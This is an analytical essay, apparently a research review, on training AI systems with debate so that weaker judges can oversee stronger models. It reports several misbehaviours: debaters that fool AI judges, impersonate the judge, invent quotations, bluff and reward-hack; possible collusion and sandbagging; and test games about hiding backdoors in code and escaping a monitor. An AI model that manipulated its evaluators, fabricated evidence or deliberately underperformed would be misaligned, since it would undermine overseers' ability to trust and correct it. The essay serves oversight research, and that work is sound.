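A separate experiment suggests that Bob knew more than he could convey to the judge. The researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for correctly judging whether her solution was right, which he learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too unlikely to revise its first impression. For the safety case, this means that when Bob's reward levels off, he may still have useful knowledge that training doesn't bring out, even if he isn't deliberately withholding it.

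### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than fifty words. They expected that a judge unable to solve the problems would have to rely more on the debate.

Without an opponent, Alice fooled this judge very quickly. A critique from Bob slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting her write a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, her accuracy was nearly as high as under the normal judge with only a critique. The rebuttal made no difference under the normal judge.

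This result is some of the best evidence that extra turns can help in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no benefit from rebuttals when a judge read finished debates, but left open whether they help during training. The result also fits the original idea that a longer debate should make up for a weaker judge, though adding one turn is a small test of that idea.

The transcripts are less encouraging. Facing the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the question. Most of his valid objections were about copying mistakes. Alice's rebuttals used bold text, capital letters and accusations against Bob. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but say the players did not behave as they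 had hoped.

Invented quotations, at least, should be easy to stop, because a program could mark any quotation that doesn't appear in Alice's solution, as Radhakrishnan's program did for quotations from stories.

### Debaters told to mislead

Another experiment tested whether the rewards could overcome bad intentions by instructing Alice, in some runs, to reach a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and in one solution she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. This happened both with and without Bob, but the judge stayed more reliable with him.

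Training removed Alice's dishonesty, which lowered her reward. But when Bob had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, he invented errors and bluffed, and training didn't correct this because it increased his reward. The judge's verdicts got worse, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, which seems right. Alice was instructed to fail but had no goal of her own that failing would serve, and solving the problem was the easier way to earn reward. The models that Jang and colleagues trained to resist reinforcement learning are a harder case. Kenton and colleagues say in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try their hardest to win. Two already misaligned models could collude, so the researchers rely on starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude.

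### Methods that didn't help

The researchers tried two ways to protect the judge without giving Alice an opponent. In one, they showed the judge two of Alice's solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, they made Alice write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with plain RLAIF and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

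Preliminary debates that allowed draws also did no better than RLAIF, and neither did debates between Alice and a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training Bob together with Alice is essential. This conflicts with *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, where a fixed critic did about as well as an optimised one.

Both results could be right. Choosing the best of a few dozen answers puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. If a model eventually learns to exploit any fixed source of reward, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, a judge with a fixed critic should work for a while and then fail. Training results are a stronger kind of evidence, but the researchers describe theirs only briefly and call them preliminary, and their fixed critics may have been poor.

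### What the word limit does

The positive results all depend on limiting how many words Bob can write. In the early runs without a limit, Bob dominated and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peaks. At 150 words, Bob was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

Bob's instructions hardly mattered by comparison. One prompt asked him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and another told him never to suggest that a solution was right. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did with either prompt. This is because Bob earns reward only from verdicts against Alice, and conceding a correct solution gives up the chance of one. When he couldn't find an error, he complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes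 won him a vote or two out of eight.

Kenton and colleagues also note that the game gives Bob an advantage, because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will survive any critique. They partly welcome this because it forces her to be convincing. But if Bob wins every time, whether or not he finds a weakness, a correct answer gets the same reward as a wrong one, and Alice has nothing to learn from.

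A word limit is a crude way to prevent this, and a developer would struggle to choose one for questions without known answers. The researchers had the answers, so they could see that accuracy collapsed without a limit. For a developer who lacked them, the main warning would be that Bob wins almost every debate, which could also mean that Alice's answers are bad.

### A similar experiment with a different result

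*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), a progress report posted on a forum, describes a smaller experiment with a similar design. Lennie Wells and Joan Velja did the work, mentored by Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the harder questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

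With this judge, debate raised accuracy more than training without a critic did, but less than training on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. With a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because that judge could already identify correct solutions almost perfectly.

The judge's verdicts still got worse. In the four-turn version, the small judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong language. It even learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and denounce it in its last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually.

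Accuracy kept rising while the judge was rejecting good work, probably because training compares attempts at the same problem. The researchers rewarded each attempt by how far it scored above or below the average of its group of eight. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Right answers still get higher rewards on average, so the model still learns to prefer them. But the judge would reject all eight attempts about 60% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Accuracy can therefore improve for a while under a bad critic, though more slowly, and the improvement stops if the judge comes to reject everything.

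Wells and colleagues caution against making too much of the results, which come from a single random seed. The researchers had also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the comparison without a critic.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
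| Problems | The model solved about two thirds at first | The model had nearly mastered them |
| Space for a critique | 50 to 150 words, after private reasoning of any length | Up to 768 tokens, after private reasoning of up to 768 |
| Who speaks last | The critic, unless there is a rebuttal | The critic |
| Accuracy during debate training | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |
| The judge during debate training | Held up much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

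Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the difficulty of the problems. They think the other team had to handicap the Qwen model by cutting its reasoning short because it could already solve and judge most of its questions. In their own study, they used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all the models' weights.

Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules of their game, in which the critic gains nothing from honesty and has the last word. They expected the same behaviour from other models and tasks. Google DeepMind's main runs had both of these rules, but the judge remained reliable, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. Harder problems can't fully explain the difference either, because Bob also dominated Google DeepMind's game until the researchers limited his words. The word limit and the stronger judge seem more likely to account for most of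 it. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit would be an easy test. If the small judge still became unreliable, judge quality would be the better explanation.

Both studies found that debate improved the model's answers and that a critic allowed to write at length learned to exploit the judge.

### An attempt at the provable rules

None of these experiments used a protocol backed by a proof. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, which is. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions from QuALITY, and larger models stood in for the human judge.

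Training had little effect. Alice behaved almost the same as the untrained model, her reward stayed around or below zero, and Bob's probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50%.

Guan and Hou's results don't support their conclusion that the incentives in the theory don't turn into something models can learn, and that this isn't just a matter of scale. They updated Alice only once every five rounds, so she got about 20 updates in a 100-round run, too few to tell where the incentives would have led her. They also list small models, limited hardware and shallow debates among the likely problems, and say that their results shouldn't count as a refutation of the protocol. The more modest but useful finding is that a small model can't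 split a claim sensibly without help. Experimenters will need either stronger models or some training in splitting claims before the game starts.

### What each side can take from this

Google DeepMind's study is the best result so far for people who put experiments first. It shows that an opponent can keep a fallible judge useful through a long training run, which no theorem had guaranteed. It also found problems that a proof about ideal players would have missed, such as Alice writing the judge's lines. The researchers found a remedy by trial and error, without fully understanding why it works.

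The remedy resembles the theorists' own rules. In their protocols, Bob only points to a step, states probabilities or picks a sub-claim at random. He never addresses the judge, so he can't influence it with long critiques or invented quotations. The experiments therefore support more restrictive protocols, although nobody designed those protocols with verbose critics in mind. These protocols still leave Alice room to manipulate the judge, because she writes the sub-claims, and she was the one who learned to impersonate the judge.

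The way the judge decides also weakens the link to the theory. In Google DeepMind's game, the verdict depends on whether Alice's final answer is right, even if her reasoning is wrong. In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice would lose if Bob showed that the fourth line of her solution was false, and the judge would need to check only that line. In DeepMind's game, the answer might still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the theoretical advantage. Alice can also earn full reward for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, which would matter a great deal if the output were a research paper.

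In Google DeepMind's runs, accuracy fell when models had to write numbered steps, the closest thing in the study to the explicit arguments that theorists' protocols require. That test had no Bob, and the judge still ruled on the final answer, so it is far from a trial of any protocol. But it suggests that making a model spell out its argument in a fixed format can reduce accuracy, which the theorems don't account for.

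### The run that would tell most

Kenton and colleagues want to move on to tasks with no clear right answer. A stronger model, kept out of training, would judge the answers in place of ground truth. This is closer to how companies would use debate, but the results would be hard to interpret because the stronger model might share the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias toward confident prose.

Before that, it would be more informative to keep the mathematics and change the rules. Contest solutions are short enough for Alice to write out every step, so the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate applies to them directly. Researchers could train the same model under the same weakened judge in five ways:

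- Alice alone, as in RLAIF.
- Alice against a fixed critic with a word limit.
- Alice against a critic who learns alongside her, with the same limit.
- Alice against a Bob who learns to point to one step but can't comment on it. The judge sees only that step and the lines it depends on, and Alice loses if the step is wrong.
- The same game with a program choosing the step at random.

They would need several runs of each kind, continuing well past the point where Alice alone starts to fool the judge. They would also need problems whose steps a computer can check, so they could measure the judge's errors on single steps without using the answers in training.

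If the pointing game kept the judge accurate, theorists would have their first evidence that the structure of a provable protocol helps in real training. The random program would show whether training Bob is worthwhile. Comparing the fixed critic with the one that learns would resolve the conflicting results from Google DeepMind's preliminary runs and the best-of-n tests.

The most worrying outcome would be if the judge accepted more and more false steps as training went on, even when it saw only one step at a time. That would mean Alice had learned to fool the judge on the smallest questions the rules can produce. Better rules for choosing the question wouldn't fix that, so developers would have to improve the judge first.

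## Do results on today's models carry over to stronger ones?

In Google DeepMind's training study, the judge scored about eight percentage points lower than the debate-trained model on the held-out problems. Each problem had one right answer, and both models came from the Gemini family. People supervising a superintelligent system would be much further behind it, often on questions with no answer key.

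Researchers disagree about whether debate's success with today's models is evidence that it will work with stronger ones. Those who put experiments first mostly treat it as evidence about the next model, and expect to repeat the test as models improve. Those who put theory first worry that the most important failures appear only when the capability gap between debaters and judge is large, so many successes at small gaps would not reveal them.

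### AISI's three kinds of test

Researchers want to know whether an alignment method will work on future models, but they can only test it on current ones. To deal with this, UK AISI proposed sandwiching, testing the assumptions of a safety case, and red-teaming in its 2025 agenda.

UK AISI worries that the tasks used in sandwiching, which people can check, may be "unusually amenable" to alignment methods. Contest mathematics shows how this could happen. Its solutions are short and each step is either right or wrong, so someone can write an answer key and Bob can often expose a mistake in under 100 words. Neither is true of a question such as whether a research idea deserves a year of work.

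Researchers could test debate on questions that no expert can answer yet but that will be answered later. For example, they could hold debates now about which new scientific results will replicate, and score the judges' verdicts a year later. This would only partly solve the problem, because the questions would still be ones that eventually get answers.

Another approach is to argue from theory that a method scales, and use experiments to check the assumptions. Under the sensitivity rules, Bob's chance of catching a lie depends on how Alice's argument splits and on whether the judge gets the last sub-claim right, not on how clever Alice is. Experimenters can measure the splits and the judge's errors on ordinary questions, without a superhuman system. But they would be measuring arguments written by today's models, and a stronger Alice might write different ones.

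In red-teaming, one group trains a model to have misaligned goals, using any data and training methods it likes within a limit on computing power. A second group, which doesn't know what the first did, then applies the alignment method. Researchers then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

Researchers have tested debate with only a mild version of this test, in which Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. The models that Jang and colleagues trained to resist reinforcement learning would be well suited to a harder version.

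Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose similar "stress tests", in which a red team tries to show that an assumption behind an alignment plan is false. When testing for misuse by people, they would give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might try harder. Debate researchers could do the same to imitate a stronger debater, by letting today's Alice practise against an exact copy of the judge before the test. This would imitate only the stronger debater's skill at persuasion, but a stronger system might also know things that nobody else in the debate does.

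### If each generation judges the next

Kenton and colleagues accept that their study is a poor guide to how people would oversee superhuman AI. Their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, and they say that a much larger gap between judge and debaters "may involve qualitatively different failure modes". They also expect subjective questions to be harder to judge than mathematics, because it is harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds good.

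They reply that the large gap may never arise. If each model judges the one that follows it, every judge faces a model only somewhat better than itself, much as in their study. People would have to trust the first judge, and their trust in each later model would rest on the judgment of the one before it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify such a chain. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent, and worked out how skill in each role rose with general ability.

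- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among the players.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite sides for three rounds, and the overseer is the judge.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides who won.

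They used the fitted lines to calculate the chance that a chain of overseers would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the first overseer. The chain succeeds only if every link does, and they chose the number of links, from one to twenty, that gave the highest chance.

| Game | Chance of success at a 400-point gap | How skill changed with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters didn't |
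| Mafia | 13.5% | Both improved, overseers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both improved, opponents faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseers improved, opponents barely did |

The chance of success generally falls as the gap grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* correctly reports that debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but the comparison favors debate because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all single debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate levels off at about 50% for wide gaps, so at a gap of 400 points the judge adds very little.

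The flat line for debaters is more encouraging. A judge of fixed ability did about as well against strong debaters as against weak ones, so better persuaders didn't fool it more often. But debate is supposed to make judges more accurate as the debaters improve. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns on three sets of questions, and mostly flat results for both roles on a fourth.

### When a chain helps

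The calculation is most useful for showing when a chain of overseers would work. Suppose an overseer beats an equally able opponent 99% of the time, and general ability adds equally to both sides' skill. A single overseer facing an opponent 1,000 points stronger wins 24% of the time. If the gap is split across a chain of six overseers, each facing an opponent about 167 points stronger, each overseer wins 97.4% of the time and the chain succeeds 86% of the time.

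If the game is even between equally able players, a single overseer facing the same 1,000-point gap wins about 0.3% of the time, and adding links lowers the odds slightly. The argument from successive generations therefore works only if the game strongly favours the overseer at equal ability. Theorists are trying to design something close to this, so people who expect models to judge their successors have a reason to want better protocols.

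The risk of failure also accumulates over time. If a new generation arrives every six months, and each handover has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of having lost control passes 50% after about 3.3 years. With a 1% chance per handover, it takes about 34 years.

These figures are illustrative, and the measured ones are rough too. The researchers tested each link separately and multiplied the results. They prompted models to deceive, and the debaters had no training in debate. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old.

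Multiplying also assumes that the links fail independently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If the links tended to fail together, the chain would survive more often than multiplication suggests. But shared mistakes make each link more likely to fail, because a judge, or a critic that shares Alice's weights, is less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself. People make different mistakes from models, which is one reason to keep some human judges even if they know less.

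### Does the gap matter, or the judge?

Kenton and colleagues wrote that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If the size of the gap determines how quickly a judge fails, tests with small gaps will give overly optimistic results. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this with small Qwen models learning grade-school word problems. The study covered 12 pairings of a model and a fixed judge, with no critic.

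Wang scored how badly each judge was fooled on a scale where 0 means it accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start and 1 means it accepts all of them. Two comparisons, chosen in advance, went against the gap explanation. In one, a three-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its model than a seven-billion-parameter judge had over another, but it reached a score of 0.5 in about 26 training steps, while the larger judge took about 90. Across all the pairings, judges that were better at recognising correct answers at the start were fooled less by the end. But even the best judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers, including one in which the model being trained added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41.

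If this holds up, it supports the argument from generations, because each new generation would supply a better judge. But the judge was at least as large as the model in 11 of the 12 pairings, and in the other it was about as good at the problems as the model, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the model. Wang also concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's own quality.

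Three judges with seven or eight billion parameters, from different developers, supervised the same model and ended with scores of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. A result with one judge may therefore not apply to another of similar size, let alone to a person. Carro and colleagues found that people and models responded differently to the same debates.

The best protocol may also change with the capability gap between the judge and the models advising it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative method in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. The cooperative method outperformed debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but debate did better with two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These results come from one pair of advising models, and a second pair was uninformative. Still, a developer who tested protocols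 with a fairly strong judge might pick the wrong one for a weak judge. Cooperation is also risky at large gaps, since two misaligned models could agree on something false.

Nobody can yet extrapolate these results to superintelligence, because the studies measure the gap between judge and model in different ways. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings, Wang compared the judge's skill at marking with the model's skill at solving, and Carro and colleagues used benchmark rankings. None of these scales covers a person judging a system far beyond human ability.

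### Adversaria and Basinland

How far a result carries over also depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In his October 2025 keynote, Irving described two extreme possibilities. He borrowed the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 laid out five possible worlds that would follow from different answers to open questions in complexity theory.

In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit any difference between what developers specified and what they wanted. Safeguards have to survive the worst case, and a partial solution can be dangerous because it makes people feel safe. In Basinland, alignment is a search among the many patterns of behaviour that training can settle into, which the keynote calls basins. If developers start close enough to a good one, automated methods and other AI systems can move the model the rest of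 the way. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* adds that Basinland "is not safe, only non-adversarial", so developers would still need to monitor their models.

Different strategies suit the two worlds. In Adversaria, researchers would need more time and a much deeper understanding of how these systems work, and developers would have to restrict deployment and tighten security. In Basinland, engineers could study what separates good basins from bad ones, build tools to steer training, and combine several partial solutions.

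Small-gap experiments should carry over much better in Basinland, where a method can tolerate some errors. In Adversaria, a method could work on every model until one is able to look for its weak point. Theory could still help in Basinland, since learning theory might explain where the basins are. Adversaria would still need experiments, because nobody could trust a security measure without attacking it.

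Training against AI judges has produced some evidence for both Adversaria and Basinland. With no opponent, Alice learned to write comments in the judge's name, and in debates before a weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from her solutions. Systems would behave like this in a small version of Adversaria. But a simple word limit was enough to keep the main debate runs stable, and Alice dropped an instruction to cheat when solving the problems earned more reward. I would put little weight on any of this evidence, because none of these models was trying to subvert its training. The keynote says that researchers don't know which world we are in, and that how people train and deploy AI may help determine it.

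### Whether the theorems carry over

A proof can cover systems that don't exist yet. The sensitivity rules, for example, guarantee a minimum chance of catching a lie however capable Alice is, which no experiment on current models can do. But the guarantee applies to a future system only if the proof's assumptions hold for that system, and several of them may become harder to satisfy as systems improve.

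| Assumption in the debate safety case | As systems get stronger | What tests on current models could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found the best strategies | Harder, because a stronger model can hold back more skilfully | Whether checks catch models trained to hold back |
| The judge is right about small questions | Probably harder, because Alice chooses the wording | Whether the judge makes more mistakes as Alice improves |
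| A model that imitates the human judge does so faithfully | Harder, once the model is capable of deception | Whether judge models can scheme yet |
| Small errors don't change the final answer | Unclear, because a stronger Alice might find sturdier arguments or take on more delicate questions | How sensitive current arguments are |
| A few bad actions can't cause serious harm | Harder, because a stronger agent can do more with each action | How much damage a red team can do with a few actions |

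The argument that a model faithfully imitates human judges may not carry over to stronger models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests arguing that the judge model isn't capable enough to misrepresent people on purpose, but leaves open whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge. If it didn't, a developer would need a new argument at about the point where the guarantee became most valuable.

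The theorists' plan also relies on intermediate generations of AI systems. The theorists want those systems to do alignment research, while Google DeepMind's researchers expect them to act as judges. Both plans fail if the intermediate systems are dishonest in ways nobody detects.

### Observations that would move each side

Researchers can study larger capability gaps now by using older models as judges. They could keep one judge fixed and train a series of increasingly capable models against it, with and without a critic, on problems with known answers. Google DeepMind's study covers a lead of about eight points. If debate still prevented reward hacking at leads of 20 and 40 points, the theorists should take success at small gaps more seriously. If it worked at eight points but failed at 20, the experimenters would know roughly where it stops working and would have a strong reason to want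 proofs about larger leads. A failure with a very weak judge would be hard to interpret, because the judge might be unable to follow the debate.

The argument from generations needs a separate test. The debate training studies described so far all stop after one judge has trained one model. Researchers could use the trained model as the next judge, repeat this three or four times, and use the correct answers only for evaluation. They could then compare the last model with one trained directly by the first judge. If mistakes built up faster than expected from testing each step separately, that would be strong evidence against using each generation to judge the next.

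Some results should also make theorists less confident in proofs. If judges made more mistakes on isolated sub-claims each time researchers used a stronger Alice, the theorems would lose their main advantage, because their central assumption would hold less well as models improved. If the error rate stayed flat across several generations of debaters, the same theorems would be much better evidence about systems that nobody has built.

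Experimenters should change their minds if obfuscated arguments appear once models can sustain long debates, especially if the judge did well in shorter ones. If a red team gave a model a hidden goal that survived debate training while the model's accuracy on checkable questions kept rising, that accuracy would no longer be a good reason to trust debate.

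## Who should do what next: people, money and time

Theory-first and empirical-first research on debate rarely need the same people, because a complexity theorist at a university can't train a Gemini model and most engineers who train such models don't prove lower bounds. But they do draw on the same grant money and the same time left before much more capable systems arrive.

### What the Alignment Project paid for

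UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It offered grants of up to £1 million and, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), up to £5 million of computing. The fund was large for the field. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, had paid for only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

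By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others had joined, and total funding had reached £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications in the first round, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant was therefore about £450,000.

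The call for proposals covered debate at length. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open questions about debate protocols alone. UK AISI told applicants not to treat the amount of detail as a ranking, because it mostly reflected what the team and its collaborators had already worked on.

The awards that funders and universities have described are less closely related to debate. The closest went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose end point follows a known probability distribution. This work is relevant to whether anyone can predict where debate training will stop. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives to deployed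 AI.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford awards. Ben Van Roy will model how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a study of what data would make agents reflect people's honest preferences. CIFAR describes Canadian awards, including those to Yonatan Kahn, who will use simulated particle-physics data to test theories of how models learn, and Bei Jiang, who will work on estimating the risk of very rare events.

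Learning theory is well represented among these seven projects, but none of them aims to improve the rules of debate. They are a small sample of the 60 projects, so the fund may still have paid for such work.

The UK government had promised a second round, which its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described as already due to open, and UK AISI expected it that summer. UK AISI now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grants. Irving, Pfau and others left for Resolution in the meantime, but UK AISI doesn't link their departure to the change in plans.

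### Work that outsiders can share

The fund relied on a claim in UK AISI's 2025 agenda that most of its open questions don't depend on progress on the others, and that a researcher can understand one without knowing the whole safety case. A theorist with no AI experience could therefore work on one. The team thought that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. In his keynote at the Alignment Conference on 28 October 2025, Irving invited researchers from other fields to work on these problems.

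Two of the fund's advisers gave reasons for spending the money on proofs. According to UK AISI, Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argued that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure. Training against a judge creates this kind of pressure. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, made a similar point about deliberate attacks.

The best evidence that outsiders can do this work is that academic theorists repaired the proof for prover-estimator debate. Two of them, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, later helped write the sensitivity rules. In its call, UK AISI had asked whether the protocol used the right definition of stability, and whether honesty could win if the players had less computing power. The new papers partly answer both questions. However, these theorists are one small group, and they worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had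 designed the original protocol.

Resolution's founders, some of whom ran the fund, now argue for a quite different way of working. They say science moves fastest when talented people share a building and talk regularly. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get six exchanges. Resolution's example is the link between debate and learning theory, where debate can supply a training signal but somebody has to work out which strategies a network is likely to learn.

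Both arguments can be right about different problems. One person working alone can determine whether a particular bound is tight. Finding out whether training reaches the equilibrium in a theorem takes game theory, an understanding of how neural networks behave and many experiments, and small separate grants would probably fragment that work.

### Where the money and people are going

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded Resolution a $160 million grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

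The Alignment Project's total comes to about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The committed part of Resolution's grant is three times that, and nearly all of it goes to one organisation. That organisation hopes to have between 40 and 80 staff in two years. It will spend the money on experiments as well as proofs, and will buy graphics processors for small and medium-sized runs but not for large training runs.

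A shortage of money is no longer the most obvious problem for theorists. Resolution says experienced researchers are scarce, that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse, and that it doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. A doctoral student in complexity theory who wants to work on debate needs a supervisor and a salary, and a university grant can provide both. The Alignment Project is unlikely to run a similar funding round this year, so replacing its university grants looks like a better use of additional public money than adding to Resolution's budget.

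### What outsiders can't train

OpenAI made the standard argument about computing when it put $7.5 million into the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says that frontier laboratories are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, partly in case today's dominant methods stop working as models improve.

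The debate experiments mostly support this. The outside groups that trained debaters used small models, or problems that their models had nearly mastered. Only Google can train a Gemini model, whatever an outside group's budget. The fund's credits for commercial models don't help, because paying to query a model doesn't let a group run lengthy reinforcement learning on it and inspect every stage.

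Outside groups can afford experiments that involve no training. Arcadia's best-of-n study cost roughly $14,000, well below the fund's smallest grant of £50,000. Adding another turn would have raised the cost to about $280,000, which a medium-sized grant could cover. Outside groups can also measure how sensitive arguments are to small errors, run studies with human judges, and train open models on problems that are hard enough for them.

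An outside group risks repeating a company's unpublished work. Google DeepMind could cheaply reduce that risk by releasing transcripts and verdicts from finished training runs. Without training any models, theorists could then check, for instance, how often a winning critique depends on a single step.

Theorists face a smaller version of the same problem. Resolution wants to use the strongest models to help with its proofs, but expects some to go long periods without being widely available. A company may refuse to share these models with an organisation whose security is weak.

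### If there are only two or three years

Irving expects that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, 80,000 Hours' summary of his June 2026 interview. On its face, this timeline favours experiments. Since Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, theorists have produced three protocols that deal with them under restrictions, and nobody has successfully trained a capable model with any of them. At that rate, theorists might produce one or two more in two to three years, and each would then need tests on small models and a developer willing to adopt it.

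A company could add a critic with a word limit to its training now. If this keeps an AI judge reliable for one more generation of models, it may do more good than a better theorem that arrives too late to use. This is a strong argument for Google DeepMind to assign its own engineers to such work, but a weaker argument against funding a university theorist, who couldn't have run that experiment anyway.

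Irving doesn't expect theorists to give developers a complete safety guarantee in that time. He told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to show companies a specific obstacle, an algorithm that fails because of it and one that doesn't, and then ask them to try the better algorithm on their own systems. Companies already choose among a huge number of possible training methods, so a proof that rules some out could help before anyone has a complete guarantee. Theorists with little time should therefore prefer questions whose answers would change the next experiment over reducing a constant in a bound that nobody can yet use.

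The time available also depends partly on what AI companies choose to do. Asked when they should slow down, Irving said "Now", and added that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to bring that about. A slowdown would help theorists more than experimenters, because experimenters learn a good deal from each stronger model and would have to wait longer for the next one.

### Can AI systems take over the mathematics?

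AI systems could remove some of the delay by doing much of the research. Resolution's case for automating theory now relies on recent progress in mathematics, and its main example is the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Resolution also argues that theorists can check their results against more sources of truth than experimenters who raise a benchmark score can.

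That advantage applies to some of the debate questions much more than others. The table takes four from UK AISI's lists.

| Question | What could check an answer | What still needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does building a good Bob for prover-estimator debate really take exponential time? | A program that verifies proofs | Which simplifying assumptions are natural |
| Do obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI systems? | Debates with planted flaws that the researchers know about | Whether today's debates are long enough to tell |
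| When are two pieces of evidence independent? | Cases that later research has settled | Whether those cases resemble the ones that matter |
| What does it mean for a debater to be honest, as opposed to correct? | Nothing automatic | Nearly all of it |

UK AISI asks the last question because current theorems give no guarantees when a problem has no answer that debate can establish. It would like a definition under which the system would still give its real best guess. An AI system could quickly propose many definitions and prove theorems about each, but somebody would still have to decide which one captures what people want from an honest adviser. AI's strength in mathematics therefore helps theory most where theorists have already turned the problem into a precise conjecture. It also makes people who can turn problems into conjectures more valuable, and Resolution says they are hard to find.

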